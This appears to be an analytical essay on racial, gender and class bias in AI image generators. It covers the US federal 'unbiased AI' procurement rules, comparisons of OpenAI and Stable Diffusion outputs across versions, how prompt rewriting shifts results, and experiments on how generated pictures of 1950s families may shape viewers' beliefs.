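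Trump and Google explain the failure differently. According to Trump's order, developers had trained the model to put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. Raghavan said that a rule meant for ordinary prompts had also affected historical ones through an oversight. The pictures fit both accounts, because a deliberate priority and a missing exception would produce the same images of the Founding Fathers.

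The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give truthful answers to factual questions, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A published diversity instruction might therefore satisfy that principle where a hidden one would not, although its results would still have to be historically accurate.

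The order opens by discussing pictures but defines its subject as models that generate "natural-language responses". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance for agencies from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, mentions image generation only on the last page. Agencies that buy image generators must use the guidance to decide what documents to request, but only "where practicable". The line between language models and image generators is also blurry, since OpenAI built 4o image generation into a language model.

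Vought's guidance lists documents that a vendor may have to supply, such as descriptions of the model, system prompts and bias test results. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The order was still in force in the autumn of 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. A Pentagon memo of October 20 describes compliance as mandatory and provides template language for contracts, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 and is less strict. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly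 disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", where the order has "historical accuracy" instead of "accuracy".

Critics welcomed the change but still had concerns. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological" could mean very different things to different people.

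None of these rules covers what ChatGPT or Gemini draws for a private customer, and under Trump's order the government should be hesitant to regulate such products. But if an agency did buy an image generator, McSherry's objection would apply to pictures of families. One official might see unsolicited ideology in the presence of a Black family in a set of ten pictures from the 1950s, and another might see it in the absence of one. Comparing the set with the census for the country and decade would give them a common standard for race, but they would need separate figures for housing, income and family structure.

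## Comparisons between model generations

In March 2025, ChatGPT switched from DALL·E 3 to 4o image generation, and OpenAI published a comparison of the people the two systems generated. One set of prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person", and another for groups, such as three construction workers. None of OpenAI's examples from either set mentions a family or a past decade.

| | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
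|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| All other groups | 3% | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| Racial entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |

The share of white people fell by 23 percentage points for individuals and 17 for groups. Most of the change came from a rise in the share of Black people, while East Asian people became less common.

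The entropy scale runs from 0 (no variety) to 1 (an even spread). A score of 0.36 is roughly what 20 pictures would have if 15 showed white people, 3 showed Black people and 2 showed people of a third group. DALL·E 3's score of 0.13 corresponds to one or two people in 20 who aren't white.

These entropy figures are lower than those calculated from the overall percentages for individuals, which are 0.21 for DALL·E 3 and 0.53 for 4o. OpenAI probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. If so, part of the overall variety comes from differences between prompts, with some producing mostly white people and others mostly Black people. Someone who repeats a single prompt for a family would then see less variety than there is across all the prompts.

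The share of prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries supports the same conclusion. If DALL·E 3 had drawn white people 90% of the time for every prompt, about 88% of the prompts ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) would have produced at least one person of another race. Only 52% did, so for nearly half the prompts the system drew the same race all 20 times. 4o still did this for 15% of prompts, and a prompt for a 1950s family could easily be among them.

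For an era prompt, a higher entropy score can be less accurate. A generator that matched the 1950 US census would have an entropy of about 0.18, closer to DALL·E 3's score than to 4o's. If the generators showed the same share of white people in 1950s American families as they do in images of individuals, DALL·E 3's 90% would be almost exactly right and 4o's 67% would be far too low. For the United States today, 4o would be more accurate.

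OpenAI separately tested for what it calls "ahistorical and unrealistic bias", using prompts that imply particular demographics without stating them, such as "the founding fathers" or "a stereotypical Indian person". The people in the images matched OpenAI's expectations 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o. The newer system was therefore more varied on prompts that leave demographics open and more accurate on prompts that imply them, whereas a blanket diversity instruction tends to reduce that accuracy. But the test includes only prompts with one right answer, so a system could score 100% and still draw every 1950s family alike.

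### Did the default turn white again?

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two newer systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana). He used four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". He generated 400 pictures per prompt with each system, 3,200 in all. The DeepFace classifier labeled 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. It labeled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black.

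Measured output from OpenAI's generators was 90% white, then 67%, then 97%. The last two figures come from different tests, and the differences between those tests could account for the whole increase.

The most obvious difference is that OpenAI's set of prompts included occupations, while Balestri's four prompts all ask for a person with no further description. If each picture had a 97% chance of showing a white person, a run of 20 would show only white people about 54% of the time. 4o drew people of only one race for 15% of OpenAI's prompts, so 4o might also have drawn almost only white people for Balestri's prompts, but nobody has published that test.

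Small changes in wording had large effects on gender. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone". The individuals 4o drew were 79% male, so a researcher comparing the two models could report a large rise or a large fall in the share of men, depending on which of these prompts they chose.

The two tests may also have accessed the image model differently. OpenAI mentions that DALL·E 3 sometimes produced no image because the chat model never called it, which implies that at least some of OpenAI's testing went through a chat model that could reword the request. Balestri used a developer interface.

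Finally, the classifiers may differ. OpenAI doesn't name its classifier, though its seven racial categories are the same as FairFace's. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran FairFace and DeepFace on pictures from Stable Diffusion, and the two agreed on race for only 55.75% of them. Agreement was over 90% in HistVis, where white people made up a larger share and the researchers had discarded faces with uncertain classifications.

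Balestri's skin tone measurements give reason to doubt some of DeepFace's race labels. He estimated skin tone from the color of each face, using several scales. Averaged over the four prompts, about 15% of Gemini's people measured as type IV or darker on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, but DeepFace labeled only 4% as anything other than white. Balestri thinks makeup and warm lighting darkened the measured skin tones, particularly for women, who made up 94% of Gemini's people. DeepFace may also have labeled some people white whom a human would not. The pictures are public, so human coders could check.

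Other studies found different results for DALL·E 3. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that it drew mostly Asian people for prompts about occupations, and mostly women in several of the roles. OpenAI's figures for the same model are 90% white and 86% male. Because results for one model can vary this much between tests, a gap between 67% and 97% doesn't establish that the newer model differs from the older one.

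Both systems received the same prompts in Balestri's study, so the contrast between them is more reliable. Both drew almost only white adults, but Gemini's were mostly women and GPT's were mostly men. Neither often drew children or old people. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, but he has no information about either company's tuning.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

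Researchers can download Stable Diffusion's older versions and run them beside the newer ones, which makes the comparison much cleaner. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) gave four versions the same prompts for 20 occupations, with five phrasings for each occupation. They generated 2,000 pictures per version and labeled them with DeepFace.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
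|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| White | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| Variation between phrasings (points) | 9.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 |

The share of men rose and then fell, while the white share increased gradually. The newest version was therefore the most balanced on gender and the least varied on race. The increase in the white share is larger than chance would produce in 2,000 independent pictures, but pictures from the same prompt resemble one another, so the increase is less certain. SDXL may also have been at a disadvantage, because Gupta and Brown generated all the pictures at 512 × 512 pixels and SDXL is designed for 1024 × 1024.

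The last row is the standard deviation of the male share across the five phrasings. Some of this variation is chance, since each phrasing had only 20 pictures per occupation. Still, newer versions don't seem to respond more consistently when the same request is reworded, so a comparison based on one phrasing of a family prompt would be unreliable.

Wu and colleagues compared the first three of these versions and also found that the gender skew grew. In SDXL, eight of ten occupations produced people of only one gender, compared with two in SD 1.5. To measure skew, they used the mean absolute deviation from an even split,

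$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x_i - \frac{1}{N}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $N$ the number of groups. For race, with six groups, the average over the occupations went from 0.162 to 0.185 and back to 0.166, so on this measure little had changed between the first version and the third.

The average hides large shifts for particular prompts. For "poor person", 57.1% of the people in SD 2.1's images were Black, while 70.5% of those in SDXL's were Asian. The MAD was nearly the same, at 0.171 for SD 2.1 and 0.172 for SDXL, because neither it nor entropy depends on which group is largest. Hardly any of the poor people were white in any version, although most poor Americans in 1959 were.

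Wu and colleagues suspect that SDXL's developers added stereotyped pictures of Asian people to its training data, which the developers haven't disclosed. SDXL also associated Asian people with low-paid work. They made up 68.1% of the taxi drivers it depicted, up from 20.9% in SD 1.5.

SDXL did better than its predecessors on another test of class. When prompted for an African man and his "fancy house", SD 1.5 and SD 2.1 still produced images of poverty, as Bianchi and colleagues had found earlier. SDXL could produce a well-dressed man outside an elegant house. It could also do this for a Congolese or Zimbabwean man, but not for an Ethiopian one. A newer model may thus be better at following a request for a prosperous family while its default images of poor people remain just as stereotyped.

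Image generators don't change in a consistent direction from one version to the next. Mucher and colleagues found that, compared with the US census, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too few white people and too many Asian people, including as CEOs and actors. Of the three models tested, it produced the widest range of skin tones but the most similar faces. Its portraits of "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" could look nearly identical. Newer versions aren't always more accurate about the past either, as SD3 produced more anachronisms than the older SDXL in HistVis.

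*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024, and concluded that general-purpose models were becoming less biased. This appears to contradict the uneven record described above, but the study used prompts for 100 random objects, such as an apple, and not for people. Its bias score combines how often a model adds objects (such as a tree behind the apple) or omits them, how evenly the unrequested objects are distributed, and how often a classifier fails to recognize the requested object.

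On the scale used by Vice and colleagues, where lower means less biased, Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. SDXL scored −1.45, worse than any of these, but they placed it in a different category, so it doesn't affect their trend for general-purpose models. Their study does not cover the race of the people in generated pictures. Their method could be useful for studying class markers, because it counts unrequested objects, such as a lawn and a new car that a model keeps adding to "a family in the 1950s".

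### The same product a year later

A generator can also change without a new name. For *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (2025), Martens, Virgin and colleagues gave DALL·E 2 the same 31 prompts about older people in autumn 2022 and again in September 2023, making 164 pictures each time. Ten evaluators recorded the race, gender and emotions of the people pictured, and judged their class from clothing and surroundings.

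White people were about five times as common as any other group in both years, and most of the people looked middle class. On average, the evaluators counted 20 Asian people in the first set and 31 in the second. Martens and colleagues report this increase as statistically significant, but their test treats the ten evaluators as the sample, and all ten looked at the same pictures. The test therefore shows that the evaluators saw a difference between these two sets, but it doesn't show that DALL·E 2 would produce the same difference again.

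A rough check can use the pictures as the sample instead. After excluding those without a readable expression, Martens and colleagues had 153 pictures from the first year and 147 from the second. If each picture showed one person, the share of Asian people rose from 13% to 21%. Even if DALL·E 2 had not changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and more often if pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike, so the rise may not reflect a change in the model.

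Martens and colleagues write that the technology was not "learning" to make more diverse pictures, but a generator of this kind wouldn't be expected to learn from use. It draws the same range of people until its developer changes the model or the system around it. In Meyer's tests of Midjourney, the families became more diverse, then were mostly white again within three months. This suggests that a developer can make such changes quickly, though Meyer's tests were less systematic.

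### Why the output moves while the data stay skewed

Suppose that a generator left to itself draws white families 97% of the time. The developer adds a language model that rewrites 40% of the prompts, and the rewritten prompts produce white families only 25% of the time. Users then see a white share of

$$0.6 \times 97\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 68.2\%.$$

If the developer removes the rewriting step, the share returns to 97%. The training pictures and the image model stay the same throughout. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether something similar explains the published figures for 4o and GPT Image 1.5.

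The same 68% could arise in other ways. Write $d$ for the white share without rewriting, $m$ for the share after rewriting and $r$ for the fraction of prompts that the system rewrites. The observed share is

$$w = (1-r)d + rm.$$

Counting faces measures only $w$. A model that drew white families 68% of the time with no rewriting ($d = 68\%$, $r = 0$) would give an auditor the same count, but its variety would remain if the developer changed the chatbot around it.

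Automatic prompt rewriting can have large effects. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that DALL·E's developer interface revised every prompt automatically. For requests for "a scientist", 76% of DALL·E's pictures showed women, compared with 0%, 4% and 32% for the three other models. About 30% of researchers worldwide are women, so the rewriting had replaced underrepresentation of women with overrepresentation.

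Reasoning can have a similar effect. To test its safety filters, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Images 2.0 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The share of generated pictures that broke the rules was 22.0% in instant mode but only 6.7% in thinking mode, because the system had learned to turn such requests into harmless ones. The test didn't involve race, but it shows that two modes of one product can respond very differently to the same words. Auditors who don't record the mode might mistake this difference for a change in the model.

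Thinking mode also searches the web, so a widely read article about Black suburbs of the 1950s could change the families it draws even if OpenAI does nothing.

Captions can change the default too. In the earlier example, white families were 90% of the pictures but 95% of those with no race in the caption. If race appeared equally often in new captions for Black and white families, that 95% share would fall to 90%, even with the same pictures. Preference tuning could then raise or lower the share of white families in the output.

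A new text encoder or a different filter can change a model's images even when the training data is similar. SD 1.5 and SD 2.1 were both trained on subsets of LAION-5B, but for SD 2.1 the developers changed the encoder and removed more sexual content. In Wu and colleagues' test, the white share of nurses rose from 66.0% with SD 1.5 to 95.6% with SD 2.1. In Gupta and Brown's larger set, the average white share across 20 occupations barely changed. Large changes for individual prompts can cancel out, so an average across present-day jobs is a poor guide to how the results changed for a single prompt about a family.

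Developers may also treat prompts about the past differently from prompts about the present. After pictures such as Gemini's Founding Fathers, an obvious fix would be to stop rewriting any prompt that mentions a historical period. Given the numbers above, "a family" would still produce white families 68% of the time, but "a family in the 1950s" would produce them 97% of the time. The model would do well on both of OpenAI's tests, and neither would show the effect on 1950s families, because one test uses open prompts about the present and the other uses historical prompts with a fixed answer.

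### What OpenAI no longer reports

When OpenAI released 4o image generation, it promised to reduce demographic bias further "in the coming months". Its system cards of April and September 2026 contain no demographic figures, so the public can't tell whether it did. The card for Images 2.5 describes the training data only in general terms, such as publicly available information and material from partners and users.

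The safety tests in these cards can't fill the gap because they assess one picture at a time. A picture of a white family at dinner breaks no rule, so a thousand of them would each pass, even though the set as a whole would be skewed.

The card for Images 2.5 contains a good method for comparing versions. OpenAI gave the old and new systems the same fixed prompts and used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which one system succeeded and the other failed. Suppose that both systems receive 200 detailed descriptions of families that specify everyone's race. Only the new system succeeds on 30 of them, and only the old one succeeds on 10. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

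Comparing one picture from each model generation works well for checking whether a generator follows explicit requests. When a prompt doesn't specify race, class or family structure, no single picture is right or wrong, so researchers have to run the prompt many times on each model and compare how often each kind of family appears.

### What a fair comparison needs

The number of pictures depends on the size of the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

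$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

pictures. A drop from 97% white to 68% would take only about 23 per version. A drop from 95% to 90%, which could decide whether a generator matches the America of 1950, would take about 430.

The researcher should run both model versions in the same week, with the same prompts in several phrasings. The account and its location also matter. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* describes pictures that contained a Ghanaian flag when the request came from a Ghanaian phone number. The researcher should test a product such as ChatGPT once through the ordinary chat window, to measure what users see, and once with as little prompt rewriting as the developer allows.

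Mucher and colleagues tested the fast version of each model family to save money, so their results for Imagen 4 Fast may not apply to the full Imagen 4.

The same classifier, or preferably the same human coders, should label the pictures from both versions, and refusals should count in the results. OpenAI rescaled its percentages to exclude cases where DALL·E 3 drew nothing, which would hide any difference in how often a system refused different kinds of prompt.

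Companies withdraw old generators, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, so a later researcher often can't generate new images from the older model to repeat a comparison. Publishing the original images partly solves this. If someone had saved 400 DALL·E 2 images of 1950s families in 2022, coders could now label them alongside 400 from a current system, using the same categories for both.

The test should also include the same prompt with and without a date. If the white share for "a family in the United States" fell by 25 points between versions, while the share for "a family in the United States in the 1950s" fell by 2, that would suggest that the developer had diversified images of present-day families and left those of 1950s families largely unchanged. If both fell by 25 points, the newer version would be applying a present-day correction to a decade in which about nine in ten American families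 were white.

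## How viewers respond to generated pictures of people

If a generator keeps drawing white suburban families for the 1950s, people who see the pictures may come to believe that nearly everyone lived that way. Or they may ignore the pictures, or discount them because a computer made them. Researchers can find out which happens by running experiments with viewers, but not by counting the faces in the pictures. So far, those experiments have mostly concerned present-day jobs and groups.

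### Six pictures and a question

For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) ran four preregistered survey experiments with English-speaking US residents. Each participant looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each person shown, such as their age and apparent race, and then estimated a percentage. For each experiment, another 135 people estimated the same percentage without seeing any pictures.

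| People shown | Standard pictures | More varied pictures | Percentage to estimate | Effect of standard pictures on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All white | One person from each of six racial groups | Who are white | Not significant |
| Accountants, math scientists or tailors | All men | Half women | Who are men | Higher |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Varying facial hair | Who have beards | Higher |
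| Middle Eastern women | All with head coverings | Half without | Who cover their heads | Higher |

The varied pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

The paper reports significance levels and box plots but not numerical effect sizes or the total number of participants. If every group had 135 people, the total was about 2,700, and each comparison between two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The study could therefore have missed a small effect of the AI label.

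The experiments also didn't include a group who thought they were looking at photographs. For pictures of the past, that comparison matters more than the one with an artist. Viewers know that an artist can invent a scene, and they might learn much more from a picture they believe to be a photograph from 1955.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe a lower estimate as less biased, but they don't compare the answers with employment statistics. For accountants, a lower estimate of the share of men may well be more accurate, since more than half of American accountants are women. For families of the 1950s, a lower estimate of the share who were white could be less accurate. Suppose people who see no pictures guess that 85% of American families in 1950 were white, and people who see six families of six different races guess 60%. The second group would count as less biased by the paper's standard, but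 its guess would be about 30 points below the census figure, while the first group's would be about 5 points below.

The all-white pictures may have had no significant effect because participants already assumed that most chefs, dietitians and journalists were white. Many Americans probably imagine a white family when they think of the 1950s, so a few more pictures of white families might not change their estimates either. That wouldn't show that pictures are harmless, because decades of television reruns and advertisements may have produced the assumption.

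The results for beards and head coverings may be more relevant to class and family structure. Viewers who saw only bearded men raised their estimate of how common beards were, so viewers who see only detached houses might overestimate how many families owned one.

In all four experiments, participants had to record each person's race, gender or facial hair just before estimating how common it was, so some may have guessed what the researchers were studying or used the six pictures as a hint. They also gave their estimates immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

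The standard pictures came from SDXL. AlDahoul and colleagues also asked it for 1,200 pictures of "a happy and healthy family", and the vast majority of the people in them looked white. To produce racially varied pictures, they tuned 12 versions of SDXL, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, and had software choose a version at random for each picture. Choosing once per picture suits families better than choosing a race for each person, and a user could set the proportions to match a census. But their classifier detected the intended race in only 70% of the family pictures.

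### Repeated exposure

Six pictures are far fewer than someone might see in a month on social media. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also found that generated pictures made people's judgments more biased. One group saw pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men, while a comparison group saw fractals (abstract geometric patterns).

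Another of their experiments shows how such an influence can build up. Participants judged whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average, and then saw an AI's answer. The correct answer was "more sad" 50% of the time. The AI had learned from people who gave that answer 53% of the time, and it gave it 65% of the time. Participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, 50.7% in their first round with it and 61.4% in their last. They gave these answers about new groups of faces before seeing the AI's answer, so they had absorbed the bias and weren't just copying.

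The label did matter in Glickman and Sharot's study, where the AI influenced participants more when they knew it was an AI than when they were told it was another person. This doesn't necessarily contradict AlDahoul and colleagues, because a picture of a chef, unlike an answer to a question, isn't advice. People might treat a generated picture as advice, though, if they had asked a chatbot what families looked like in the 1950s.

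Glickman and Sharot also found that people's judgments improved when the AI was accurate. If this extends to images, generated pictures that matched the historical record could correct mistaken beliefs about the past.

### When users accept unexpected people

In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied when users accept generated pictures that differ from what they had in mind. Each of 29 students at one American university chose a subject, such as "the women's suffrage movement", and made a collage of ten pictures to represent it. The students began with an ordinary generator and then tried to improve their collages with three other systems, all of which used the same image model, FLUX.1 Schnell.

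| System | What it did with the prompt | Average number of pictures replaced | Added pictures that the user already had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Used it unchanged | First collage | 98% |
| Diverse | Added a descent and gender for each person | 1.7 | 95% |
| Reformulative | Offered more detailed versions | 2.9 | 90% |
| Agonistic | Offered contrasting interpretations, with reasons and Wikipedia sources | 3.1 | 67% |

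The Diverse system used the leaked ChatGPT rule about descent and gender. Participants often rejected its pictures of historical scenes as inaccurate. One said the people in its pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked like modern people put into the wrong period. Participants also felt less in control with it than with the ordinary generator.

Participants were more willing to accept diversity when the system explained it. A student working on women's suffrage hesitated to include women who weren't white, because many American suffrage leaders held racist views. The student changed their mind after reading that Black women had led suffrage organizations of their own. Participants gave diversity as a reason for adding a picture 45% of the time with the Agonistic system and 24% with the Diverse one. The figures in the paper's introduction are 48% and 28%.

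Some of the Agonistic system's interpretations departed from the subject requested. For "the signing of the Declaration of Independence", it offered pictures based on Haiti's declaration. A student found this eye-opening, but the pictures would not help someone who needs an illustration of Philadelphia in 1776.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite the study as suggesting that users are more receptive to diversity when it has a transparent and authentic context. The study is weak evidence for a general rule, because its sample was small and the Agonistic system differed from the Diverse one in several ways at once. It gave reasons, cited sources and let users choose, and any of these could have made its pictures more acceptable. Testing a version of the Diverse system that only added an explanation under each picture would have separated the effect of context from that of choice.

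That version would also most closely match a likely use. A chatbot could draw a Black family outside their house in 1955 and add a caption, with a source, saying how many Black families owned homes. Shaw and colleagues give some reason to expect that users would accept this picture more readily with the caption than without it. But their study looked at whether people accepted pictures for a collage and didn't measure whether they changed their minds about the past.

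Viewers judged pictures by familiarity as well as accuracy. One student making a collage of "an Arab person" acknowledged that Sudanese Arabs belonged in it but left out a picture of one because it didn't resonate. Users might reject an accurate picture of a 1950s farm family for the same reason and keep generating new ones until they got the suburban family they expected.

### Can people recognize a skew?

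Viewers might resist a model's default way of depicting people if they knew about it, but a single picture doesn't reveal it. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tried to make these defaults visible by blending many pictures into one. They had SDXL generate over 1,000 portraits for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". For each prompt, they then lined up the faces and took the median color at each point.

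The researchers then showed the 40 blended portraits to 150 American adults and gave another 141 a table with the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. On average, both groups noticed that people in criminal and vulnerable roles had darker skin and white-collar workers had lighter skin. Those who saw the portraits spent 56 seconds on them, while those who saw the table spent 83 seconds on it.

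In the *GLEaN* survey, agreement that AI treats all groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale, and trust in AI output fell from 3.64 to 3.13. The survey had no control group that saw neither format, so some of the decline could have come from answering questions that were plainly about bias. Participants also answered direct questions about gender and skin tone, which is easier than noticing a pattern unprompted.

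Ding and colleagues' results are compatible with their conclusion that portraits communicate bias as effectively as tables, but don't establish it. Given the group sizes and strict significance threshold, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Participants rated the table slightly higher for clarity, though the difference wasn't significant.

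For families of the 1950s, a blended portrait would hide the most important information. Suppose that 10% of the faces in a set are darker than all the others. The median then falls at the

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.1}{0.9} \approx 44\text{th percentile}$$

of the lighter faces, instead of the 50th. The portrait would therefore look almost the same whether the set was 90% white, which is close to the 1950 census, or 100% white. A table would show the difference immediately. Blending also requires one face in the same position in every picture, so it wouldn't work for families.

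*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotypical, but awareness of stereotypes alone didn't stop them from choosing ones that seemed harmless. A cheerful white family on a lawn would probably seem harmless to most people. If a generator offered pictures of ten varied families and most users published that one, the published pictures would be less varied than the generator's output.

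### Altered pictures of real events

Research on doctored photographs offers stronger evidence that pictures can change what people believe about the past. In *Changing History* (2007), the psychologists Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed Italian participants original or altered photographs of two protests, in Beijing in 1989 and Rome in 2003. People who saw the Rome photograph with added signs of violence remembered the protest as more violent than people who saw the original.

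In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a set of photographs and later saw AI-edited versions of some of them. The edited versions led to more false memories of the originals, and turning them into short AI-generated videos strengthened the effect. The same could happen in families who use AI to restore or animate old albums. If a model gives a grandfather a better coat or lightens his skin, his relatives may come to remember him that way.

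Both studies concern particular events or pictures that participants had some memory of, but most people alive today have no memory of the 1950s to distort. They might be easier to influence because they have less to compare a picture with, or harder to influence because one invented family is little evidence about millions of real ones.

### Invented history in circulation

People also see generated pictures of the past outside experiments. *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes social media accounts that use AI narration and AI images to present invented stories about slavery or Reconstruction as lost history. Other users made videos with OpenAI's Sora in which Martin Luther King Jr. shoplifts or wrestles Malcolm X.

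Despite his headline, Greene gives no audience figures for the history accounts. The tens of millions of views he describes went to channels that carried fake news about Black celebrities. He also competes with the history accounts for readers and asks for subscriptions in the same article, so he has an interest in making the problem look large, although he may be right.

His clearest example of deception involves videos set in the present. In November 2025, Sora videos showed Black women boasting of selling their food stamps, and Fox News reported the story as real before correcting it. This shows that journalists can mistake generated people for real ones, but not how many viewers believed the videos or whether they still did after the correction.

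The same limit applies to the nostalgic pictures of rural families that Germany's AfD party has published. Their circulation is evidence that people have seen them, but people who already long for that version of the past may be the most likely to share them. If a survey found mistaken beliefs among the party's followers, researchers couldn't tell from it whether the pictures had caused those beliefs.

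### Testing pictures of past families

None of these experiments tested whether generated pictures change beliefs about who lived in past families and how they lived. AlDahoul and colleagues asked about the present. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić paid participants to look for anachronisms in pictures, and the participants didn't report what they believed about the period.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see one of four sets of pictures: 1950s American families as a generator depicts them by default, families chosen to match the census, families divided equally among racial groups, or landscapes. To disguise the purpose, researchers could ask participants to choose illustrations for a magazine. Participants would later estimate what percentage of families in 1950 were white, poor, homeowners, or married couples with children.

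The researchers should score each estimate by its distance from the historical figure, so that an error in either direction counts. They should also ask viewers how much family life has changed since the decade pictured. If the default pictures make single mothers or grandmothers raising children seem recent, the answers would show it even if estimates of race stayed the same.

Half of the participants in each group should be told that the pictures are archival photographs, then learn the truth at the end, and the other half should be told that an AI made them. Detecting a small effect, of 0.2 standard deviations, would take about 390 people in each group being compared, or roughly 3,100 for all eight combinations of pictures and labels. To repeat the questions a month later, the researchers would need to recruit more people, because some would drop out.
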